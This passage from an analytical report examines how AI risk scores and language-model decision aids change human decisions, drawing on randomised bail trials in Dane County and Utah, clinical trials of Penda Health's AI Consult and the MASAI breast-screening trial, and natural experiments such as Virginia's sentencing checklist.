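The published analyses use interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. They cover 1,891 people, each counted only for their first arrest in the study period. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) submitted a summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, in January 2024. Ben-Michael and colleagues still used the interim data in the version of the analysis they published in 2025, and they present its results as an illustration of their method.

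### How many decisions changed

The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published can be arranged in the same way as the lender's.

| Recommendation | Judge saw the assessment | Cases | Signature bond | Cash bail | Cash bail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | No | 599 | 510 | 89 | 14.9% |
| Signature bond | Yes | 613 | 543 | 70 | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | No | 344 | 195 | 149 | 43.3% |
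| Cash bail | Yes | 335 | 162 | 173 | 51.6% |
| All cases | No | 943 | 705 | 238 | 25.2% |
| All cases | Yes | 948 | 705 | 243 | 25.6% |

In Dane County, the judge's bail decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw the assessment and in 69.9% when the judge did not. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the data are compatible with an increase of about 2 to 10 points. The 75.5% figure alone could wrongly suggest that the assessment largely determined the judge's decisions.

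The provision effect on cash bail as a whole is close to zero. By coincidence, exactly 705 people in each group received a signature bond. As in the lender's office, two opposite changes cancel out. The cash bail rate fell by 3.4 percentage points when the assessment recommended a signature bond and rose by 8.3 points when it recommended cash bail. A simple calculation from the counts gives standard errors of about 2 and 4 points, respectively, so only the rise is clearly larger than chance would produce.

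Applying the range formula to each recommendation separately, and weighting by the number of cases, gives a share of decisions changed between about 5% and 51%, ignoring sampling error. Under monotonicity, which assumes that a recommendation never pushed the judge the other way, the share is the lower limit, 5.2%. This estimate differs slightly from the rise in agreement because the group with the assessment happened to include more recommendations for a signature bond, which the judge usually follows anyway.

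The upper limit is hard to believe because it requires that nobody would have received cash bail both with and without the printout. The judge read the same police statement and heard the same lawyers in either case, and someone with a long record who was arrested for a serious offence would surely have received cash bail either way. Under the less extreme assumption that at most 2% of decisions moved away from the recommendation, the assessment changed between 5% and 9% of decisions. That seems a reasonable reading of the trial, although the data don't prove that 2% is the right limit.

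For some people the effect was larger than 5% suggests. Among those who received cash bail after the judge saw a recommendation for it, at least 16% (1 − 43.3/51.6) would have received a signature bond if the judge had not seen the recommendation, again ignoring sampling error.

If monotonicity holds, the assessment also changed the outcome in about 17% of the cases in which the judge alone would have gone against it. The figure was 23% among lay people in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, but the comparison is rough because the judge never recorded a first decision.

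The average may also hide differences between men and women. In Imai and colleagues' counts, the rate of cash bail with the assessment was lower among women (16.2%, against 20.9% without it) and higher among men (28.2%, against 26.4%). They regard this as suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men at high risk. It had no substantial effect on racial differences. With only 400 women in the data, the change among them could easily be due to chance. Even so, an output that ignores gender can affect men's and women's cases differently, since it may correct different habits in the person who reads it.

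### Whether the decisions became more accurate

A judge who follows a good score more often should make fewer mistakes. This is hard to check because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which is known as the selective labels problem. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

Randomisation gets around part of the problem. Cash bail is unnecessary if the person would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. Because cases are assigned at random, the share of such people must be about the same in the groups with and without the AI output. Each of them receives either a signature bond, where their good behaviour can be observed, or unnecessary cash bail. So if the share who receive a signature bond and commit no new crime is higher in one group, the share who receive unnecessary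 cash bail must be lower in that group by about the same amount.

The earlier counts by Imai and colleagues show how this works. Without the assessment, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. Unnecessary cash bail must therefore have fallen by about 0.7 points, although no one can identify which people received it unnecessarily. The share of people who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two changes reduced wrong decisions by 1.7 points.

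The margin of error on that figure is about 7 points in either direction, so it gives no reason to think the assessment helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for people's characteristics, also found no significant improvement, whether they counted new crimes, new violent crimes or missed court dates. The trial is too small to rule out a modest gain or loss, but it shows that an output can change at least one decision in twenty without a detectable benefit.

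A likely reason is that the assessment is not very good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including this one, in which the usual measure of predictive performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1.

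If the assessment had made the decisions alone, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate only a range for the difference, because the trial had no group in which the assessment decided. The judge is clearly preferable to the assessment if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

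So the judge's reluctance to follow the assessment may have been sensible. But when the researchers looked separately at cases with each recommendation, they found no sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override. They also searched for a rule, based on the assessment's three scores, for when to show it to the judge. The best rule they found would show the assessment only for people with fairly high scores and a flag for violence, and would reduce the rate of wrong decisions by just one percentage point.

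### Judges who decide from paper files

The same research group ran a second trial in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate a new kind of risk score. The judges' work there looks more like a benefits official's, because a Utah judge makes the first bail decision by reading a file in an online system, with no hearing and no lawyers. The file contains the charges and a police statement of a paragraph or two, and the judge can search criminal records online. The trial randomly assigned each person to have the assessment included in the file or left out, and anyone arrested again stayed in the same group.

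The data cover 9,855 first arrests. The figures below for agreement and the share of decisions changed are calculated from the published shares, using subtraction and the formula for the range.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without the assessment | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement with the assessment | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Release without cash bail, assessment withheld | 74.8% | 18.3% |
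| Release without cash bail, assessment shown | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Share of decisions changed | 5% to 51% | 5% to 42% |

In Utah the assessment made judges more lenient by 5.3 percentage points, far more than chance would produce in a sample of this size. In Dane County the change was close to zero, yet the minimum share of decisions changed is about the same in both places. The Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the assessment when the two disagreed, but there were enough disagreements of the other kind for the changes to cancel. Utah's judges were much harsher than the assessment, so nearly all the changes it could cause were toward leniency. In 53% of all the cases they decided without seeing it, they imposed cash bail when it recommended release, and in only 5% did they release someone against its recommendation.

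An authority that measured influence by the change in the overall release rate would have concluded that the assessment mattered in Utah but not in Dane County, even though both places used the same software and its minimum effect on individual decisions was about the same.

In Utah, among people whom the assessment recommended releasing, judges who did not see it imposed cash bail on about 80%, and judges who saw it did so on about 72%. On balance, the recommendation reversed roughly one in ten of the decisions that would have gone against it. That rate is lower than in Dane County, even though Utah judges had thin files and so less information to weigh against a score. Perhaps they were less worried about being too strict because a later hearing can change the first decision, but the two places differ in so many ways that this is a guess.

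In Utah, when the assessment recommended against simple release, judges who had seen the assessment released 15.6% of people, compared with 14.7% for judges who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance. If it were real, some recommendations would have had the opposite of their intended effect, perhaps because a judge expected a high score and saw a moderate one.

### What judges carry from one case to the next

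All these estimates assume that showing the output in one case doesn't affect decisions in other cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is doubtful whenever the same person decides cases with and without the output, and that Dane County is a clear example. The trial they examined had only one judge, who saw the assessment in every second case for months.

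If the judge, like the lender's officers, applies lessons from earlier recommendations to the odd-numbered cases, decisions made without the assessment come to resemble those made with it, and the trial understates the assessment's influence. The judge may instead ignore the assessment even when it is provided, because people like to treat similar cases alike and it is missing from half of them.

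Restricting the analysis to first arrests, as the researchers did, does not help with either habit, because the judge also remembers other people's cases. It only prevents one person's earlier case from affecting their later one. Randomising by person, as in Utah, has the same limit.

Raji and Liu put the idea into a simple model. A judge who disagrees with the recommendation follows it with some probability, which they call responsiveness. Earlier studies usually treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge. Here it can change with the judge's experience in the trial, in three ways:

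- It rises with the share of cases in which the judge sees the output, because people rely more on information that is always there.
- It falls as the judge sees more high-risk warnings, because the capacity to act on them is limited.
- It falls as the judge sees the output make more mistakes.

A trial could substantially understate the effect of permanent use if judges follow a score less often when they see it in only some cases. Suppose a judge who sees the score in every case follows it in 30% of disagreements, while a judge who sees it in half of all cases follows it in 20%. If judge and score disagree in 30% of cases, permanent use changes 9% of decisions, but a trial that shows the score in half of all cases finds a change of only 6%. Even a larger, properly randomised trial would give the same result, because it measures the effect of seeing a score half the time, and offices do not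 use software that way. In a memo headed *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

The second mechanism would instead make the trial overestimate the score's influence in permanent use, because a judge in the trial sees only half as many warnings as a judge who always has the score. The third depends on whether the judge finds out about mistakes, and in bail decisions the outcome usually comes too late, if at all, for the judge to learn much from it. The direction of the error is therefore generally unknown.

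Imai and colleagues had tested for effects of one case on another and found none that were statistically significant. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the kind they have in mind. It reshuffles the order of the cases with and without the assessment, and checks whether the real order fits the judge's decisions better than the reshuffled ones. But every reshuffling keeps the share of cases with the assessment at one half. After enough cases, the judge's running average of how often the assessment appears settles near one half whatever the order, and the judge's responsiveness settles too. A test that varies only the order therefore can't detect an effect of the share. Their argument seems right, although the test could still have detected a more immediate effect, such as a harsh recommendation in one case making the judge stricter in the next.

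To illustrate how much the problem could matter in practice, they divided the Dane County cases among two or three imaginary judges and simulated the judges' decisions with the model. Changing how often each judge saw the assessment changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. These results show how far estimates could move if the model is correct, but they are not evidence that real judges behave this way. The data also include only 154 non-white women, so any estimate for them is unstable.

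As a remedy, they propose randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the output and others never do. Researchers could also give some judges the output in a quarter of their cases and others in three quarters, to test whether responsiveness depends on that share. Randomising judges requires a much larger trial. If judges' rates of cash bail typically differ by 10 percentage points, a comparison of five judges who always see a score with five who never do has a standard error of about 6 points, however many cases each judge decides. Such a trial could not distinguish an effect the size of Dane County's from the differences between judges. A small court therefore has too few judges for this design, and randomising only cases would give it a precise answer to what may be the wrong question.

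Because the trial included only one judge, the standard error of 2.0 points reflects only how much the result might vary if that judge had decided a different set of cases. It doesn't account for how differently another judge might have used the same printout.

### Child protection and language models

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a screener at the child protection agency makes a similar decision about whether the agency should investigate. The economists Grimon and Mills used a randomised trial to study a risk tool for these screeners. The problem of selective labels is less severe here, at least in principle, because a hospital records a child's injury whether or not the agency investigated, whereas a bail court never sees how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The problem remains, because an investigation may itself prevent the injury,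 and a child who stays safe afterwards may have been in danger when the report came in. The screener's decision is also an early step, like the fraud flag in the Commission's examples, so a trial has to count investigations as well as the children whom the agency finally removes.

The evidence from courts covers simple point scores, so it may be a poor guide to language models, which give reasons as well as a result. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an openly available language model, the same inputs that the assessment uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail for each defendant in Dane County. It imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. But no judge saw its answers, so this tested the model as a replacement for the judge, not as an adviser.

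A withholding trial could test a language model as an adviser. Staff would again have to store the output for every case, using settings that always produce the same answer to the same prompt, as the researchers did for Llama 3. If the model recommends an outcome, the analysis is the same as for the assessment. If it only summarises the case, researchers have no recommendation to sort the cases by. Without that sorting, the minimum share of decisions changed in Dane County would have fallen from about 5% to 0.4%, and the maximum would have stayed at 51%. Researchers would need to sort the cases by a feature of the stored summaries instead, such as whether they mention a missed court date, and choose that feature before looking at the decisions.

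## Clinical trials of AI decision support in patient care

Medical trials of AI advice are often much larger than the court trials, and several involve language models. But most test whether patients do better, which may not show whether the advice changed decisions, because a patient may do equally well after two different decisions. A trial's usefulness for measuring influence depends on whom the researchers randomise and what they record about patients whose clinicians did not see the advice.

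### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

When a trial randomises patients, the same clinician works both with and without the AI output, so habits can carry over from one patient to the next. Raji and Liu identified the same problem in Dane County.

Randomising clinicians reduces this problem, provided that colleagues do not pass on what they learn. The price is precision, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar results. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

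design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ measures how alike the results of the same clinician's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than other patients' results) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of patients by the design effect gives the number of individually randomised patients who would provide the same information.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a Kenyan trial planned with about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5. These figures imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.006 between the outcomes of patients who see the same clinician, so the 9,347 patients in the main analysis provide about as much information as 6,200 independent patients. That ρ is for treatment failure. Prescribing probably depends more on the clinician's habits,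 and with a ρ of 0.05 the same patients would be equivalent to only about 1,700 independent ones. A trial may therefore be less informative about decisions than its size suggests.

When a whole ward shares an alarm, researchers have to randomise wards or clinics. They often use a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts without the software and the clinics switch it on in random order until all have it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for a trial of this kind. The weakness of the design is that most of the data collected without the software come from the early months, so a new guideline or a bad flu season can look like an effect of the software. Analysts correct for this by comparing clinics within the same month, but they can't do so after the last step, when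 every clinic has the software.

### Running the model silently

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during visits. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there are comments the clinician can open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything.

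*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, when Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", in which the model checked the notes and the software stored its responses without showing them to the clinician.

This is the same precaution as computing the Dane County assessment for every case, and it is especially useful for alerts because they appear in only some cases. If an alert flags 5% of patients and changes the treatment of a fifth of them, it changes only 1% of all treatments, a difference that chance could easily hide. Comparing these patients with those whom the model flagged without showing the alert reveals a difference of 20 percentage points.

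Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first it was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing little. It later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the silent group. By the formula for the range, seeing the output in this later period changed whether a visit ended with an unresolved red alert in at least 20% and at most 60% of visits.

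Penda achieved this by refining the instructions that determine when an alert appears and cutting the average response time to under three seconds, without using a better model. Managers and colleagues also coached clinicians, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked among their peers'. A panel of physicians who did not know which visits had involved the tool found only 4% fewer treatment errors with it in the first month, a difference that chance could explain. They found 13% fewer in the following seven weeks, so an estimate of influence from the first month would have been badly out of date by the third.

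Clinicians would have resolved some alerts anyway. In the silent group, the model's first check produced a red alert in 45% to 50% of visits, but only 40% of visits ended with one. In at least 5% of visits, the clinician dealt with the problem without seeing a warning, perhaps by finishing the notes. Counting every resolved alert as advice followed would therefore overstate the tool's influence.

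The tool also affected visits in which it raised no alert. Among clinicians who had it, the share of visits with a red first check fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because they had learned to avoid common mistakes. Their remaining alerts may therefore concern harder cases than those in the silent group. Korom and colleagues found 32% fewer diagnostic errors in visits with a red alert, about twice the reduction across all visits, but the flagged visits in the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

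The rate of unresolved alerts is also based on the model's own ratings of the notes, and clinicians knew that managers were monitoring it. They could lower the rate by writing more in the notes without changing how they treated the patient. The physicians on the panel also saw only the notes, and when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

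### What patient outcomes leave out

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial in the same network from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers. Half had the tool, and the software disabled it for the others. This time nobody received extra incentives to use it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

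Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw difference, probably in part because one busy clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others.

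A result like this is compatible with almost any amount of influence. The tool may have changed few decisions, or it may have changed many for patients who would have recovered under either treatment. Helpful and harmful changes may also have cancelled out. Even if the tool changed many decisions and improved outcomes overall, the trial could have missed the benefit. If the tool changed the treatment of 100 in every 1,000 patients and five of them avoided a treatment failure as a result, failures would fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000. The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10, but it could miss a smaller one.

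The trial's other measures reflect clinicians' decisions more directly. Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate. Notes written with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of showing an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan as notes written without it.

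Specific treatments changed much less. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and to 79% when they did not. There were only 315 such patients, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 6, even before allowing for similarities among one clinician's patients. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were also similar (4.7% and 5.5%). Clinicians may have followed much of the advice by documenting more thoroughly, which would explain why the notes improved more clearly than the prescriptions. Clinicians followed 77% of alerts at least partly, but that figure probably greatly overstates the tool's influence on treatment.

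### Recording the clinician's view first

An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, so the notes written before the click recorded the clinician's own view. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,469 such records from 2024. In 62% of them, clinicians did not change their notes after the feedback. Physicians who reviewed the records judged 115 of the model's recommendations actively harmful, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, a risk in the clinician's first notes was absent from the final ones.

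The review gives an idea of both kinds of influence, but it had no control group. Clinicians add to their notes throughout a visit, so they might have made some of the changes without the advice. Some harmful recommendations may have matched what the clinician already planned. A clinician can also read the feedback, change the treatment and forget to update the notes.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result. If the AI score exceeded a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Researchers can therefore identify from the records exactly which scans reached the meeting only because of the AI. The study does not show how seeing the score would affect a radiologist's reading of a scan.

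### Alerts that clinicians dismiss or never open

Hospitals use many alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early antibiotics matter. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, argues that hospitals should judge these alerts by whether they change care safely, not by how accurately they predict. Judging them this way requires records of what staff did. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a study of a staggered introduction in Korean hospitals, did not measure whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts, so its patient outcomes can't show how far the alerts changed decisions.

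Some sepsis trials report what clinicians did. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai hospital in which an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, and within three hours from 89.0% to 94.5%. The alert therefore changed at least about 8% of decisions with a one-hour limit and 5.5% with a three-hour limit, although the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes. When a decision is mainly about timing, the share changed depends on how large a difference in timing counts as a different decision.

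The same review describes a randomised study of 598 patients in which the alert also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. A pharmacist may be harder to ignore than a pop-up, but the two hospitals also differed in how quickly they treated patients without an alert.

Comparing alerts that clinicians acted on with alerts they ignored is an unreliable way to measure an alert's effect, because clinicians choose which alerts to act on. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in a study of a sepsis alert called TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours than when they left the alert unaddressed. The review treats this as evidence that the alert can improve outcomes. But clinicians may have acted fastest where sepsis was obvious, and they would have treated many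 of those patients promptly anyway. A silent control group would show how soon clinicians treat such patients without an alert.

Alerts have a limited direct effect if staff dismiss most of them. If an alert appears for 10% of patients and staff dismiss it 90% of the time, it can directly change treatment for at most 1% of patients. Tools that a clinician must open have a similar limit. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that use of a language-model tool in an emergency department fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. The odds that a doctor opened the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but the average patient stay was 4.9 hours both in the unit with the tool and in the unit without it.

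The absence of an alert can also change a clinician's decision. In early tests at Penda, the tool showed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added the green mark so that they could move on. A clinician who waits for a warning may also stop looking for problems once none arrives. A log of dismissed alerts would miss this effect, but a trial that compares all patients, including those without alerts, would include it.

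### Mortality estimates that prompt a conversation

Many patients with advanced cancer die without discussing with their clinicians what they want from treatment. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) reported a stepped-wedge trial of prompts to start these conversations. A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying, and clinicians received prompts to talk with those at high risk. The trial took place in nine oncology clinics between 2019 and 2020 (*Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology*).

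*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports later results for 20,506 patients. Conversations took place in 3.4% of encounters with high-risk patients without the intervention and 13.5% with it. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the intervention changed whether a conversation took place in 10% to 17% of such encounters. The range is narrow because conversations were rare in both groups, so few changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

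The rate of systemic therapy (drug treatment such as chemotherapy) at the end of life also fell, from 10.4% to 7.5%. The model identified patients for a conversation with their clinicians and never recommended stopping treatment. Those conversations presumably led some patients and clinicians to choose differently. An authority that classified this system by the content of its output would see only a risk estimate and a reminder to talk, not the effect on treatment.

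The trial tested the model's estimates and the prompts together, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the AI. Clinicians might have responded almost as well to prompts based on a simple rule, such as cancer stage. Testing this would require another group that received prompts without the model's estimates. The trial also counted documented conversations, so part of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, although that could not explain the drop in treatment.

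### A score that decides who gets a second look

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women, used an AI score to decide whether a scan needed a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Scans scoring 1 to 9 had one reader and scans scoring 10 had two. The radiologists saw the score from the start, and for scores of 8 or more they could also display marks on suspicious areas after their first look.

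An earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), gives results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The middle row of the table below comes from subtraction, and the table omits 306 women whose scans received no score.

| AI score | Readers | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
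| 1 to 9 | One | 36,815 | 440 (1.2%) | 36 |
| 10, outside the riskiest 1% | Two | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 |
| 10, flagged among the riskiest 1% | Two | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 |

In the full trial, radiologists recalled 2.1% of women in the AI group and 1.9% in the control group. Ignoring sampling error, the recall decision therefore changed for between about 0.15% and 4% of women. The AI score affected the procedure much more, because it removed the second reader for about 92% of women. For these women, a second radiologist saw the scan only if the first referred it to a consensus meeting.

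If a tumour with a score of 3 was overlooked, the score would thus have removed the best chance of finding it, although the AI had recommended nothing about treatment. Similarly, the Commission's draft classes a benefits system as high-risk because it assesses which applications for healthcare need closer examination. An authority that looked only at final decisions would find a small effect in MASAI and miss that the software had determined how carefully people examined each case.

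On average, this influence appears to have been beneficial. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and the AI group had almost the same number of false alarms with 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women emerged between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the control group. This difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out the increase of more than 20% that the researchers had set as unacceptable.

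The trial can't show which part of the procedure produced the benefit. The score set the number of readers, but radiologists also saw from it how likely cancer was before they looked at the scan, and the marks directed their attention. Lång and colleagues explain that the aim was "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI" by making radiologists more cautious about recalling women with low scores and less likely to overlook cancers in scans with high scores.

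They conclude from the stable rate of false alarms that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias. This inference is weak because, if the design worked as intended, false alarms would fall among women with low scores and might rise among those with high scores, leaving the total unchanged. Checking this would require scores for women in the control group, whose scans the AI never analysed.

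The lack of AI scores for the control scans also makes it hard to interpret how radiologists treated the women scored in the riskiest 1%. They were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but in the full trial they recalled only 38.9% of them. This low rate doesn't establish that they decided independently, because the score's effect depends on how many of the same women they would have recalled without it. The score nearly doubled the rate if they would otherwise have recalled 20%, but made hardly any difference if they would have recalled 38%. The researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms for analysis with newer software, so someone could still score the control scans and find out.

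### Withholding a useful output

An ethical objection to silent mode is that it can hide a warning that could have protected a patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician, with help from AI Consult, referred a Kenyan infant with a heart defect to a specialist. She said that on any other day she would have missed the defect and the child would have gone home. Nobody can verify that about a single case, but if the tool had been in silent mode, it might have stored a warning that nobody read. Korom and colleagues planned for this by checking, whenever a patient in the silent group came to harm, whether a hidden alert could have prevented it.

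Researchers usually justify withholding a treatment in a trial on the grounds that nobody yet knows whether it helps. This justification is reasonable for many AI tools. In the review of AI Consult's earlier version, over half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes, and the later trial did not establish that patients did better. However, the uncertainty is about the tool's output as a whole, and a particular red alert may be plainly right. The justification also weakens as evidence accumulates. After MASAI, a Swedish clinic would need a better reason to withhold the same system, although women in the trial's control group did receive the established standard of two readers.

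A staged rollout is another answer to the objection. If an organisation can train and supervise only some of its staff at first, the others have to wait, and choosing them by lot is at least as fair as choosing them by seniority. Penda introduced the tool to half its clinicians on this basis. The ethics committee required no consent beyond Penda's general form, partly because patients would have received the same care during the rollout without the research. This argument holds only if the delay is necessary. The model cost about four US cents per patient in the later trial, so cost alone hardly justifies a delay. The need to coach clinicians and watch for errors is a better reason, and Penda's first month suggests that this need was real.

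Trials can also limit the harm if the researchers' expectations prove wrong. MASAI's researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's cancer detection rate had dropped to 3 per 1,000. They checked this rate only after about 80,000 women had enrolled, so the check could mainly protect women who enrolled later. However, they monitored the overall recall rate throughout. Women could opt out, and 0.2% did. The Swedish authority waived written consent, whereas patients in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues gave written consent after learning that clinicians might use AI.

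Another solution is to delay the output instead of withholding it. The clinician records a decision before the software shows its result, and the patient still benefits from any correction. ScreenTrustCAD used nearly this design. It suits second opinions better than outputs that people normally see first, such as MASAI's score or a summary. Researchers could also keep silent mode but show everyone the warnings about the most serious dangers. They then couldn't measure how much those warnings influence decisions, though those warnings may have the most influence.

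The objection is weaker for many preparatory tools. An official who does not receive an AI summary of a claimant's medical reports still has the reports, so withholding the summary deprives the claimant of little if the official has time to read them. When time is short, the summary may be the only account of the illness that the official reads. Withholding it would then be hardest to defend, but this is also when measuring the summary's influence matters most.

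## Natural experiments from rollouts, cut-offs and calculation errors

Most offices that use advisory software never run a trial. Researchers can still estimate the software's influence through a natural experiment, in which an accident or an administrative rule led officials to see its output in some cases but not in similar ones. The estimate depends on an assumption about why officials saw different things in different cases, and that assumption differs from one design to another.

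### Rollouts

When an agency introduces a tool, researchers can compare decisions before and after. A direct comparison is risky, since agencies often adopt software as part of a wider reform. Researchers therefore look for cases that the tool did not cover and subtract the change in those:

effect = change in covered cases − change in other cases

A difference-in-differences design compares the change among cases covered by the tool with the change among the rest. If the share of cases ending in a jail sentence falls by five percentage points among covered cases and three points among the rest, the estimated effect of the tool is a two-point reduction. The design assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the tool. Nobody can observe whether they would have, but the assumption is more plausible if the jail rates of the two groups moved in parallel for several years before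 the tool was introduced.

Virginia introduced a risk checklist statewide in July 2002 to keep more nonviolent offenders out of prison. It covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as age, employment and past convictions. If the total was low, the checklist recommended diversion, which meant probation or, for some people facing prison, a shorter jail term.

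*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the checklist, but that it did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety. The article's *Online Appendix* (2023) estimates that the checklist increased the share of people who went to jail or prison by 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.9.

This is surprising, because the checklist could only recommend leniency. In a 2019 draft of the article, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that it shortened sentences by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and lengthened them by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a warning. The changes cancelled out, as in the lender's office, so the average provision effect was close to zero.

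Other rollout studies point to larger effects. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) covered 22 observational studies of risk tools and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, where the odds are the number of people jailed divided by the number not jailed. If a court used to jail half of its defendants, this ratio would lower the share to 39%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small, but eleven percentage points would be more than most of the court studies have found.

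The figure is unreliable, however. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. One likely problem is that courts often adopt a risk tool because they already want to jail fewer people. A before-and-after estimate of the tool's effect then includes the effect of that wish.

### Cut-offs

Virginia's recommendation depended on a fixed cut-off in the score. Defendants one point below and one point above the cut-off have similar records, but only the first group gets the recommendation. A regression discontinuity design compares these defendants. It measures a content effect, because both groups have a score in the file and only the recommendation differs. The result applies only to defendants near the cut-off.

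The design assumes that nobody adjusts scores to move defendants across the cut-off. In Virginia, a prosecutor who wanted leniency could have done this by leaving out a point. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether defendants' age, sex, race, recent convictions or guideline sentence changed abruptly at the cut-off, and found no sign that they did.

In the 2019 draft, defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below. In the published appendix, the difference in sentence length is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The standard error is 0.8 months, so the true difference could be very small or about twice the estimate.

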